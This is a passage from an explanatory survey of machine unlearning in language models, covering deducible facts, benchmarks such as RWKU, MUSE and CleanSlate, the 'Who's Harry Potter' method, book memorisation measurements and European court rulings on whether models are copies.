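recall = the largest value of |U ∩ M| / |M| over all minimal sets M.

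In the first version of the family, a method that removes the original fact along with "Ada's child is Ben" and "Ben's father is Carl" has a recall of 3/4, but the original fact can still be deduced through Dora. Any recall below 1 means that there is still at least one way to deduce the fact.

For their test, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 other facts, such as jobs and birthplaces, and wrote 48 rules of deduction. They fine-tuned four language models on these facts and used each method to remove 55 relationships separately, starting again from the fine-tuned model each time. The table gives averages for the two larger models. The task vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the fact, then changes the original's weights in the opposite direction to the copy's changes.

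| Model | Method | Recall when the model keeps at least 80% of other facts | Other facts kept when recall is at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Gradient ascent | 75% | 77% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | NPO | 70% | 69% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Task vector | 58% | 64% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Gradient ascent | 73% | 72% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | NPO | 44% | 74% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Task vector | 48% | 63% |

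Wu and colleagues don't report how many of the 55 facts could still be deduced, but the averages imply a minimum. If the average recall is 75%, at most three-quarters of the facts can have had a recall of 100%, so at least a quarter could still be deduced. The true share could be slightly lower, because the recall calculation covered only some of the possible minimal sets.

Closing more routes damaged more of the model's other knowledge. Even in the best result with a recall of at least 80%, removing a single relationship also erased 23% of the model's other facts, or about 160. The minimal set for one relationship can contain more than ten facts, still far fewer than 160. Facts about family relationships were damaged more than those about jobs and birthplaces, which were less similar to the target. When the aim was only to remove the target itself, gradient ascent succeeded with little other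 damage. None of the methods had a retain term, which might have reduced the losses.

### Choosing which facts to cut

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) try to close the routes with fewer deletions. Their system searches the model for chains of facts that support the target and discards those that don't imply it. It then weights each fact by the model's confidence in it and selects a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose deletion breaks every remaining chain. This favors deleting facts in which the model has little confidence.

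Two routes from Ben to Ada go through Carl, one directly and one through Dora. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.5 in "Ben's father is Carl", 0.6 in "Ben's sister is Dora" and 0.9 in each of the other two links. Cutting each route at its weakest link removes facts with a total confidence of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. Deleting "Carl's wife is Ada", which is part of both routes, removes only 0.9.

Wang and colleagues tested this on two recent open models, using 100 facts about characters in the Harry Potter books, such as Ron and Ginny Weasley being siblings. For each route to a fact, the forgetting score is 1 if the model now gets any link wrong. Otherwise it is the relative drop in the model's confidence in the weakest link. "Nearby facts" is the share of other facts about related characters on which the model's answer stayed the same. These are the results with NPO:

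| Facts deleted | Qwen3.5-27B, forgetting | Qwen3.5-27B, nearby facts | Gemma4-31B, forgetting | Gemma4-31B, nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.568 | 0.897 |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.965 | 0.647 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.777 | 0.700 | 0.900 |

Gemma's perfect forgetting score in the second row is worthless, because its score on a separate reasoning test also fell to zero. The minimum cut avoided that collapse but left many routes at least partly open. In Qwen, deleting the targets alone broke most of the routes, presumably because the training also damaged related, untargeted facts. When Wang and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, NPO's target-only score was −0.168, which means the model had become more confident about the supporting facts.

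The method can only cut routes it finds. In Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid routes, compared with 2,794 when Wang and colleagues searched a map of the characters' relationships built from the books. The results also got worse as the number of targets grew. In Qwen, the average forgetting score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 for 50 facts to 0.73 for 200.

Outside family trees, it is often unclear whether a removed fact can be inferred from other facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) points out that real-world inferences may be uncertain or depend on context. The city where a government meets is probably the capital, but the Dutch government meets in The Hague and the capital is Amsterdam. Someone has to decide how probable a conclusion must be before the facts that support it must also be removed.

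Deep unlearning also requires more than the strict definition, because the retrained reference model would still contain any facts about Carl and Dora that came from documents nobody asked to delete. The strict definition therefore gives Ada little protection if she wants to keep her relationship to Ben private. But going further means deciding how far a deletion should spread through connected facts, and Yoon and colleagues argue that even a complete map of those facts doesn't settle this.

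### Testing removal on famous people

For real people, even a list of the relevant training documents is usually missing. *RWKU* (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning; Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around this problem. The task is to make a model forget 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia, with no forget set or retain set provided. Jin and colleagues had the model write its own texts about each person and used those as the forget set.

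The benchmark has 13,131 test prompts about the 200 people. Some are sentences from Wikipedia with a blank to fill in, and others are direct questions. More than half are attacks of nine kinds, such as role play, questions in other languages and reversed questions whose answer is the person's name. Another 11,379 prompts cover neighbouring facts that the model should keep. Jin and colleagues used only questions that Llama 3 could answer beforehand. The scores below are for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, averaged over 100 people removed one at a time. They measure word overlap with the correct answers as a percentage.

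| Method | Blanks | Direct questions | Attacks | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
| Refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |

Refusal training looked successful on direct questions, but the model still filled in most of the blanks. Every method also damaged neighbouring facts. Removing several people at once was harder, and gradient ascent began to destroy the model at 30 people.

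Low scores are much weaker evidence of removal. The last method in the table only tells the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person. It changes no weights, yet it has the lowest scores on all three tests of forgetting. RWKU also has no retrained reference, so NPO's 21.0 on direct questions could be too high or too low. Yoon and colleagues therefore treat RWKU as a test of how robustly a method suppresses knowledge.

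Some test prompts may also give away part of the answer. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that some unlearning tests give the model so much new information that they re-teach it what it had lost. RWKU's attacks include background hints and multiple-choice questions, which could do this to a lesser degree. A correct answer to one of them is weaker evidence that the model still knows the fact than a correct answer to a plain question.

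### Where Stephen King ends

Jin and colleagues chose people as targets partly because they thought a person has clear boundaries. One of their examples is forgetting the novelist Stephen King. The model should lose the fact that King wrote *The Shining* but keep the name of the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

This line is workable, but others are possible. Yoon and colleagues point out that "forget Stephen King" could cover the facts of his life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the adaptations. If it covers his books, a model that can describe Jack Torrance, a character King invented, retains part of the novel. King's marriage is also a fact about his wife, who may not want it removed.

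RWKU uses a procedure to decide such cases. Jin and colleagues collected the pages linked from each person's Wikipedia article, then used page views and GPT-4's judgement to select the neighbouring facts. The resulting boundary is precise enough to test, but a different procedure would have produced a different boundary and different scores.

Retraining would not preserve RWKU's boundary either. Many pages about the film of *The Shining* mention King, so a model retrained without any document that names him would probably know less about the film's cast too. RWKU would count that loss as damage, although the strict definition requires it for that forget set.

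Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, note that researchers usually turn a request about a person or a book into a set of sample texts and then make the model unlearn them. Whoever selects the samples decides, at least roughly, what the request means.

The same difficulty arises with a single sentence. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Anyone who knows the tower's address can infer the forgotten fact from that sentence. Locate-and-edit methods such as ROME don't answer the question, because an engineer still has to choose which associations to change.

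### Asking only for silence

A much narrower request, that a chatbot stop stating one sentence whatever else it knows, avoids most of these problems. A developer can test this without a retrained reference by agreeing on a list of prompts and a maximum rate at which the sentence may appear. A novelist who is tired of readers asking a chatbot about an old lawsuit may be satisfied with this and not care whether the model's weights still hold the details.

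By this standard, some of the failures above count as successes. Gradient ascent removed single family relationships with little damage when it didn't also have to remove the other ways to arrive at them, and a prompt instruction almost completely stopped Llama 3 from answering direct questions about famous people.

A request to remove "Paris is the capital of France" is fully precise only if it means that exact string of words, and then a simple output filter is enough. Most people would also want to block "France's capital is Paris" and its translations, so someone has to decide which sentences mean the same thing. That is easier than deciding everything that belongs to Stephen King. But the person making the request has to accept that a user may still work out the fact from the answers to two other questions.

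## The attempts to make models forget Harry Potter

A novel contains far more text than a single fact, and it is less clear what forgetting it means. A publisher who asks a developer to make a model forget the Harry Potter books may want it to stop reciting passages word for word, or to forget the story, including who Harry's best friends are. The publisher may instead want to remove what the model learned from the books about writing, such as how to pace a chapter or how children at a boarding school talk. A model can meet one of these requests and fail the others, just as most people who have read the books could retell the plot but not reproduce a page.

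Retraining without the books would also satisfy the three requests to different degrees. The model would lose most of its ability to recite them, unless other documents contained copies. It could still learn much of the story from reviews, fan sites and summaries of the films. It would lose any skill it had gained only from these books, though nobody knows how much that is.

### Training on generic replacements

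The best-known attempt is *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), in which two Microsoft researchers, Eldan and Russinovich, worked with the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. They found that gradient ascent didn't work well. In their example, "Harry Potter went up to him and said, 'Hello. My name is ___'", penalising the model for predicting "Harry" mostly damages its understanding of "my name is". In a sentence about Harry's two best friends, lowering the probability of "Ron" just makes "Hermione" the most likely answer.

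They therefore wanted to give the model something else to predict, namely the word that a model without any knowledge of the books would have chosen. They estimate it as follows:

1. Train a copy of the model further on the books, along with synthetic discussions and encyclopedia-style entries about them. This "reinforced" model tends towards Harry Potter even without a clear cue, and continues "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione.
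2. Have GPT-4 list expressions peculiar to the books and suggest a generic replacement for each. The resulting dictionary has about 1,500 entries, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts", "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Jon" for "Harry".
3. Put the replacements into the text, run the original model on it, and record the raw score of every possible next token. Then run the reinforced model on the unaltered text, and lower the score of every token that it favours more than the original model did.
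4. Fine-tune the original model on the unaltered text, with the token that now has the highest score as the correct answer at each position.

The formula for lowering the scores is

v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline),

where v_baseline and v_reinforced are the two models' scores, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and α is 5. Suppose "Ron" has a score of 10 in the original model and 12 in the reinforced one, while "Tom" has 8 and 7. The new score for "Ron" is 10 − 5 × 2 = 0. "Tom" keeps its 8 and becomes the word to predict.

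The subtraction sometimes fails without the dictionary. If the original model ranks "Ron" just above "Hermione" and the reinforced model reverses their order, the formula lowers only "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" on top. Replacing the names first removes the cues that point to either character.

One training passage includes the phrase "They directed their wands". Given the original text up to "their", the fine-tuned model learns to predict "gaze" instead of "wands". Replacing names can create inconsistencies. From the sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the model would learn that Harry introduces himself as Jon. Eldan and Russinovich saw this problem in early results, so they excluded a name from the training loss after its first appearance in a block of text.

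The abstract puts the cost at about one GPU-hour of fine-tuning, although the paper also mentions half an hour on four GPUs, which would be two. Either is tiny compared with the 184,000 GPU-hours that Meta used to train the model. These are some of the reported scores:

| Measure | Before | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, judged from the model's completions | 0.290 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity, from the probability of book-specific words | 0.244 | 0.006 |
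| ARC-challenge (school science questions) | 0.440 | 0.414 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 0.577 | 0.557 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 0.807 | 0.796 |

For the first row, GPT-4 wrote 300 prompts based on passages from the books and then graded the model's completions. A detail unique to the books counted five times as much as a typical theme, such as wizards, that the prompt hadn't mentioned. The second row is an average over 30 prompts. For one of them, "Harry Potter studies", unlearning cut the probability that the next word would be "magic" from 22% to zero. Neither score measures whether the model can continue a passage word for word.

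Both parts of the method were necessary. The model still named Harry's best friends when Eldan and Russinovich left out the dictionary. They could match the familiarity score with the dictionary alone, but only by lowering the model's scores on the other benchmarks more.

### What the model still knew

Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves. When asked for famous fictional schools, the model listed Hogwarts but attributed it to a "Harry Hex" series by a different author. It still filled in "Mudblood" when given a sentence to complete about the insult for wizards with non-magical parents. The two researchers describe the leaks as the kind of thing you could learn from Wikipedia, and suspect that they come from material their training text did not cover, such as information about merchandise and the theme park.

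They also published the model and invited others to test it, since they doubted that their own prompts would find everything it had retained. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) tested the model and concluded that removing Harry Potter is harder than they had reported. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) describes getting around the unlearning simply by asking in Russian. The model correctly explained that Harry Potter is a character in a series of novels by J. K. Rowling and identified Dumbledore.

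The Russian answers are good evidence that the model had not forgotten the story, but they do little to show that it retained anything from the books themselves, because a model retrained without the books would also know who Harry Potter is. The English answers differ more from what that retrained model would say. In one, the fine-tuned model described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director". Eldan and Russinovich expected their method to remove related knowledge such as the Wikipedia article, and assumed that further training on that material would restore it.

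A test based on completions can also count feigned ignorance as forgetting. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) examines safeguards such as prompts and filters, and its examples of "correct unlearning" include Llama 2's reply to a sentence about Hermione's time-travel device. The reply denies any knowledge of such a thing but includes a nervous giggle and a wink.

Later methods also concentrate on the words that carry the knowledge. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, find these words without a second model or a dictionary. They hide the nouns in a question and measure how much the probability of each token in the answer changes. They combine this change with a measure of the model's uncertainty to score each token, then apply the unlearning step only, or mainly, to the tokens with the highest scores. This improved results on TOFU's invented authors and on hazardous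 knowledge. Both tests use questions with short answers, in which a few tokens carry most of the information. But a publisher may want a novel's wording itself removed, in which case almost every token matters. Eldan and Russinovich had a related worry that their own method might not work for non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names and more abstract ideas.

### Testing recitation and story separately

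Eldan and Russinovich did not compare their model with a retrained reference. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, made this comparison possible by starting with a model that had not trained on the Harry Potter books. They fine-tuned one copy on the books (the forget set) and articles from a Harry Potter fan wiki (the retain set), which produced the model that has to forget. They fine-tuned a second copy on the wiki alone to serve as the reference.

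MUSE has six criteria. The first three concern the owner of the data and the others the developer:

- **Recitation:** given the start of a passage, how much does the model's continuation overlap with the real one?
- **Knowledge:** how much do its answers to questions about the books overlap with the correct answers?
- **Privacy:** can an outsider tell that the books were in the training data?
- **Utility:** can the model still answer questions about the retain set?
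- **Scale:** does the method still work when the forget set is larger?
- **Repeated requests:** does it still work when deletions arrive one after another?

The privacy score is

(A_unlearned − A_retrained) / A_retrained,

where A is the probability that a random passage from the forget set looks less familiar to the model than a random passage it never saw. If A is 0.5 for the reference and 0.3 for the unlearned model, the score is −40%, which means that the forgotten text still looks too familiar. A large positive score means that it looks suspiciously unfamiliar. Lee and colleagues accept anything between −5% and 5%.

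They tested eight methods on the books. In the table, "wiki training" means the method also continues to train the model on the wiki, and "wiki predictions" means it keeps the model's predictions on the wiki close to the original ones.

| Model | Recitation | Knowledge of the books | Privacy | Knowledge of the wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
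| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, wiki training | 0.0 | 0.0 | −26.5 | 10.7 |
| Gradient ascent, wiki predictions | 16.0 | 21.9 | −40.2 | 37.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | −24.3 | 0.0 |
| NPO, wiki training | 0.0 | 0.0 | −30.8 | 22.8 |
| NPO, wiki predictions | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5 | 44.6 |
| Task vector | 99.7 | 52.4 | −57.5 | 64.7 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 18.0 | 55.7 | 56.5 | 63.6 |

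The reference scored well above zero on both tests of forgetting, because any fluent continuation shares some words with the real one and the wiki contains the answers to some questions about the plot. The four methods that scored zero therefore removed too much, and they also destroyed most or all of the model's knowledge of the wiki. NPO with steady wiki predictions came closest to the reference on recitation and knowledge, but its score on the wiki was 30 points lower.

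The last row shows the difference between the first two requests most clearly. The method almost stopped the model from reciting the books, but the model still answered questions about them nearly as well as before. Eldan and Russinovich reported the opposite, but MUSE did not test their full procedure. Its version leaves out the dictionary and the final fine-tuning. Instead, it combines the word probabilities of the original and reinforced models each time it generates a word. Eldan and Russinovich had already found that this half of their method did not work on its own. The row is therefore fair evidence that a model can stop reciting books and still know what happens in them, but weak evidence about their published model.

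No method passed the privacy test on the books. On a second collection, of BBC news articles, gradient ascent came close with a score of 5.2%, but it left the model with no knowledge of the retain set. Lee and colleagues tested the last two criteria only on the news. Knowledge of the retain set declined as the forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens. It also tended to fall with each of four successive deletions, so a publisher with many titles would run into both problems.

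These results date from July 2024, before SimNPO and AltPO. The settings were also poorly suited to the books. Lee and colleagues stopped each run of gradient ascent and NPO after the first pass through the data that left the wiki score below the reference's. The model's score was already below the reference's at the start, so this rule would normally have ended the runs after one pass. Gentler training might have done less damage.

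### How much of a book a model can hold

The MUSE experimenters had deliberately trained a model until it recited the books almost perfectly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text ordinary models had memorised without such training. It tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated e-books that several developers have used for training.

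Their procedure moves through a book ten characters at a time. At each point, it takes 100 tokens, gives the model the first 50, and calculates the probability that the model continues with exactly the next 50:

p = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99).

A product of 50 probabilities is usually tiny. Even if the model gives every token a probability of 90%, p is only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if p is at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts. Extraction coverage is the share of the book's text, measured in characters, that falls within at least one extractable continuation.

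Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights has a coverage of about 96.3% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the first book in the series. The table shows coverage at stricter thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model and book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
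| Llama 1 65B, Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B, Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Sandman Slim | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

All three models had trained on both books, so presence in the training data does not determine how much a model memorises. Larger models generally memorised more than smaller ones, and newer Llama models more than older ones of similar size. Popularity probably matters too, because a famous book has a larger corpus footprint, meaning all the places in the training data that help a model reproduce it. Even in Llama 3.1 70B, most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%.

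The high figures are not due to chance. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on four books published after Llama 3.1 had finished training, they could extract only copyright notices and popular quotations.

The procedure for measuring coverage keeps supplying the correct text, so it does not show that anyone could extract the whole book in one run. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output. They used a search method that looks for the most probable text and gives the same result every time. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so their program inserted the next chapter heading. This produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most differences were in formatting and spelling.

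This makes the early success with Llama 2 less reassuring. Eldan and Russinovich worked with a model a tenth of the size, and smaller models generally memorise much less of any book. Their familiarity scores would also have missed long recited passages that contained no distinctive names. A convincing test would apply their method to Llama 3.1 70B and measure the coverage again.

### The influence on style and skill

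It is much harder to test whether a model has lost what it learned about writing from a book. Eldan and Russinovich asked their model for a short story in the style of Harry Potter. Before unlearning, the story began with the title "The Adventures of a Young Wizard". Afterwards, it began, "It was a dark and stormy night, and I was all alone". The model no longer connected the name with wizards, but it may have kept everything the books had taught it about dialogue or plot, which it could use in other stories.

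Researchers usually count it as a success if a model's general abilities survive unlearning. But an author who wants a book's influence undone would want some of those abilities, such as predicting other novels, to decline by as much as the book had improved them. For one series among trillions of tokens, that improvement is probably very small, perhaps smaller than the difference between two training runs on the same data. If so, an unmodified model might already pass a test for the right amount of decline, and a method that visibly worsened the model's prose would have gone too far.

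This request has the least support in copyright law. Cooper and colleagues note that training texts may influence a model's output to varying degrees, but much of the output is not substantially similar to any of them. Substantial similarity is the usual test for infringement in the United States.

### Whether the model is a copy

If a model can recite a book, the model itself may be an illegal copy, even if no user ever asks for the text. Two European courts reached opposite conclusions on this question within a week of each other.

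In the German case, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them almost exactly in response to simple requests such as "What are the lyrics to the song [title]?" OpenAI argued that its models store only statistical patterns. On 11 November 2025 the court ruled that memorised lyrics are a reproduction even if they exist only as probability values. GEMA did not have to show where in the model they were. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* adds that the court refused to apply the European exception for text and data mining because the exception covers temporary analysis, not lasting copies. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the output, not the users who typed the requests. OpenAI has appealed. Deutschlandfunk's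 *Rechtsstreit* (2026) reports that the company maintains the ruling misunderstands how its models work and that they hold no copies someone could simply call up.

The English case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. The picture agency Getty Images originally claimed that Stability AI had copied its photos during training. It dropped that claim largely because the evidence indicated that the training had taken place outside the United Kingdom, as Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains. It also dropped its copyright claims over the generated images. That left the claim that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this on 4 November 2025. It held that an infringing copy must at some time have contained or stored the work, and that the model never had, according to Mondaq's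 *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*. Getty took this point to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, a company whose model generates songs. The works included "Mambo No. 5" and "Daddy Cool". According to Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno*, the court held that a stored work is a copy even if users never see it directly, provided that a simple, open-ended prompt can retrieve its whole content. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model with JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some detail. The court ordered Suno to stop using the works in this way and to disclose its revenue from them, and held it liable for damages, as Rath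 (2026) also notes in *Klage der Gema*. Suno plans to appeal.

The courts' definitions conflict less than their results suggest, since both require the model to contain the work in some form. The courts were also considering different kinds of models on different evidence, and the Munich court had examples of a model reproducing songs in response to simple prompts. But the English court looked at whether the model had ever stored the work, while the Munich court inferred storage from what could be retrieved from the model. These approaches would lead to different results for a model like Llama 3.1 70B if a judge accepted that weights store only patterns, however reliably they reproduce a book.

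Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to decide whether a model contains a copy of a work by how easily the work can be extracted. Under this approach, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first Harry Potter book, because a few words are enough to produce the whole text every time. It does not contain a copy of *Sandman Slim*, which they could not extract. The difficult cases are books that can be extracted only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that such a model holds the ingredients of the book but not a copy. They compare it with Microsoft Word, which can produce any novel ever written but contains none of them. Lemley, a law professor, discloses that he has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits they discuss, including the one brought by Kadrey.

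Lemley and Cooper also raise a serious objection to their own conclusion. Suppose the real text has a probability of one in 1,000, while each alternative has a probability of one in 100 million. The real text rarely appears, but it is 100,000 times as likely as any alternative, whereas Word is no more likely to produce one novel than another. A search for the most probable continuation may find the real text at the first attempt. A better extraction technique could therefore turn a model that isn't a copy into one that is, without anyone changing its weights. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer may change as the evidence improves, and they call the likely legal outcome unsatisfying as policy.

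Even a model that counts as a copy may be legal in the United States. Courts there have so far mostly treated training language models as fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, and the same defence might cover the finished model. A court might also consider the copy trivial if safeguards make it very hard to extract. If both defences fail, statutory damages can reach $150,000 per work, and a court can order the destruction of infringing copies. Companies that release their weights are more exposed, because each download makes another copy. Users downloaded Llama 3.1 70B about 105,000 times from one website in May 2025, according to Cooper and colleagues.

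Removing the book from the model would be a milder remedy than destroying the model, but Lemley and Cooper doubt that anyone can remove it completely. Under a test based on extraction, complete removal might not be necessary. A model that no longer reproduced the book's text, exactly or nearly exactly, might no longer count as a copy even if it could still describe the whole plot. But text that has only been suppressed can resurface. Lemley and Cooper cite experiments in which fine-tuning a model on some books made it reproduce text from others in its original training data. They point out that the fine-tuned model's weights differ from those of the model the public uses, so it is unclear whether a court would blame the original developer for that text.

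## Stopping models from reciting chosen songs and books

A songwriter or publisher who wants a model to stop reciting a work will normally name the work. GEMA's case against OpenAI, for example, concerned nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", as Mondaq reports. But most unlearning methods train on a forget set, so somebody has to turn the title into a list of passages. They could use the text of the work itself or search the training data for everything that may have taught the model to recite it.

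*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, CleanSlate, to compare these choices. Its aim is suppression, which means the model should stop reciting the requested works but still recite other works, answer questions about both and keep its general skills.

### Where the words of a song turn up

Jha and colleagues found lyrics from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a Python file on GitHub, in a newspaper report about a flash mob, and on a programming forum, where someone had used them as filler text. A food review works the chorus into a passage about a sandwich. All these texts are part of the song's corpus footprint.

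To estimate its size, they searched a text collection used in the later training of the open OLMo 3 models. They measured coverage, the share of a work's words that lie inside an exact match of at least N words. For this song, coverage was 94.2% with N = 5 and 56.4% with N = 25, and the matches came from at least 147 documents. Five words can match by coincidence, so the 25-word figure is better evidence of copying. Both figures miss copies with different spacing or capitalization.

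A song's footprint can form quickly. Morgan Wallen's "Smile" came out on 31 December 2024, and a snapshot of the web from January 2025 already contained all of its lyrics, in matches of at least 50 words. Part of a footprint can also be older than the song. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd came out after the OLMo collection's cut-off date, but matches of seven words or more cover about 20% of its lyrics because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Deleting every match would therefore also delete lines of the poem.

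A large footprint doesn't prove which documents taught the model to recite a song. The passages that models can recite are often heavily copied ones, such as choruses, but a chorus is also easy to continue because it repeats itself. Two models gave high probabilities to parts of The Weeknd's "Drive" where the chorus repeats almost the same words, even though the song was released after they were trained.

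### Completing text that was not in the training data

A forget set may be too small even if it includes every exact copy of a passage. In the retraining experiment from *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, removing exact copies deleted only 0.05% of the training text. Stopping nearly all of the completions required removing every stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with any of the passages, which deleted about 31%. That filter covered more than 100,000 passages at once, so one song would require far less deletion. But any filter that matches short overlaps also removes a lot of ordinary language.

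Many of the completions that survived the removal of exact copies came from templates, such as the sentences one genealogy website reuses for different surnames. The researchers searched for the origins of a few randomly chosen surviving passages and found near-copies of every one. After the strictest filtering, the remaining completions were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no sign that a model had composed a complicated passage independently.

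The researchers then produced the effect deliberately. They chose texts that were newer than the models, including a long tweet and a blog post about a quantum chip, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. Some versions had enough tokens replaced with random ones that no long stretch of the original remained. After fine-tuning on versions of the tweet with half the tokens replaced, even a model with 0.5 billion weights reproduced the original word for word. Training on short, separate chunks mostly failed to produce the effect. Few passages have thousands of damaged copies on the web, but a hit song may come closer than most because people mishear its lyrics and quote parts of them.

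A model retrained without a song's official lyrics might therefore still recite the song. It would meet the strict definition of unlearning for that forget set, but that would be little help to a songwriter who wanted the model to stop reciting the song.

### How CleanSlate measures recitation

CleanSlate uses the measure that Cooper and colleagues applied to books, but with shorter passages. The program gives the model 100 characters of a work and calculates p, the probability that the model will produce exactly the next 100. As in the book tests, a passage counts as extractable if p is at least 0.001, and the program moves forward ten characters at a time.

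Suppose the next 100 characters make up 25 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 80%. Then p is 0.8²⁵, or about 0.0038, and the passage is extractable. If unlearning lowers each probability to 70%, p falls to about 0.00013 and the passage no longer counts as extractable. By this measure the unlearning has completely succeeded, although the correct token is still the most likely one at every step.

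A user could still get the passage by trying repeatedly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), which introduced this kind of measure, accounts for repeated attempts. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.00013 and 10,000 attempts, it is about 73%.

The benchmark contains 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 annual charts for 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, most of them from Project Gutenberg, a library of mainly public-domain texts. Jha and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. For each model, they drew 50 works that it should stop reciting from those with at least 5% of their passages extractable, though only 38 works qualified for the smaller OLMo 3 model. They used all the other works to check for collateral loss. Another 12,088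 questions tested what the models knew about the works, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep, and six standard tests covered general skills such as mathematics and coding.

Three of the forget sets came from searches of training data. Two of the searches used BM25, a standard keyword method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, and one looked for the longest exact matches. The fourth set was the text of the requested works, cut into the same passages as the test. Jha and colleagues treat this set as a check on the benchmark rather than a practical method, because it trains the model on the test passages. But a similar method is realistic, since a publisher could easily supply the text of a book.

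### Search results against the original text

These are the averages for the six models with SimNPO, the method that did well on invented authors. "Fall in recitation" is the net drop in the number of extractable passages.

| Forget set | Fall in recitation, requested works | Fall in recitation, other works | Questions about the works, change in points | General skills, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
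| Keyword search, early training data | 21.4% | 23.4% | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| Keyword search, later training data | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Exact-match search, later training data | 21.6% | 26.2% | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Text of the requested works | 99.4% | 86.3% | −6.5 | −5.5 |

With the search-based sets, the models lost slightly more of the works they were supposed to keep than of those they were supposed to stop reciting. The imbalance was worst for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights when the set came from the keyword search of early training data. Its recitation fell by 28.9% for the requested works and 51.2% for the others, or about 170 and 5,700 passages, though many of these overlap. The larger OLMo 3 model did best, with recitation falling by 43.1% for the requested works and 30.8% for the others. The smaller OLMo and Qwen3 hardly changed.

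The unlearning method also contributed to these weak results. When Jha and colleagues reused the keyword-search sets from early training data with other methods on three of the models, recitation of the requested works fell by 10.5% with SimNPO, 32.8% with RMU and 98.2% with UNDIAL. SimNPO might have been more effective with stronger settings, since it went through the forget set once and gave forgetting an eighth of the weight it gave to retention, while the other two methods went through the set twice and weighted both equally.

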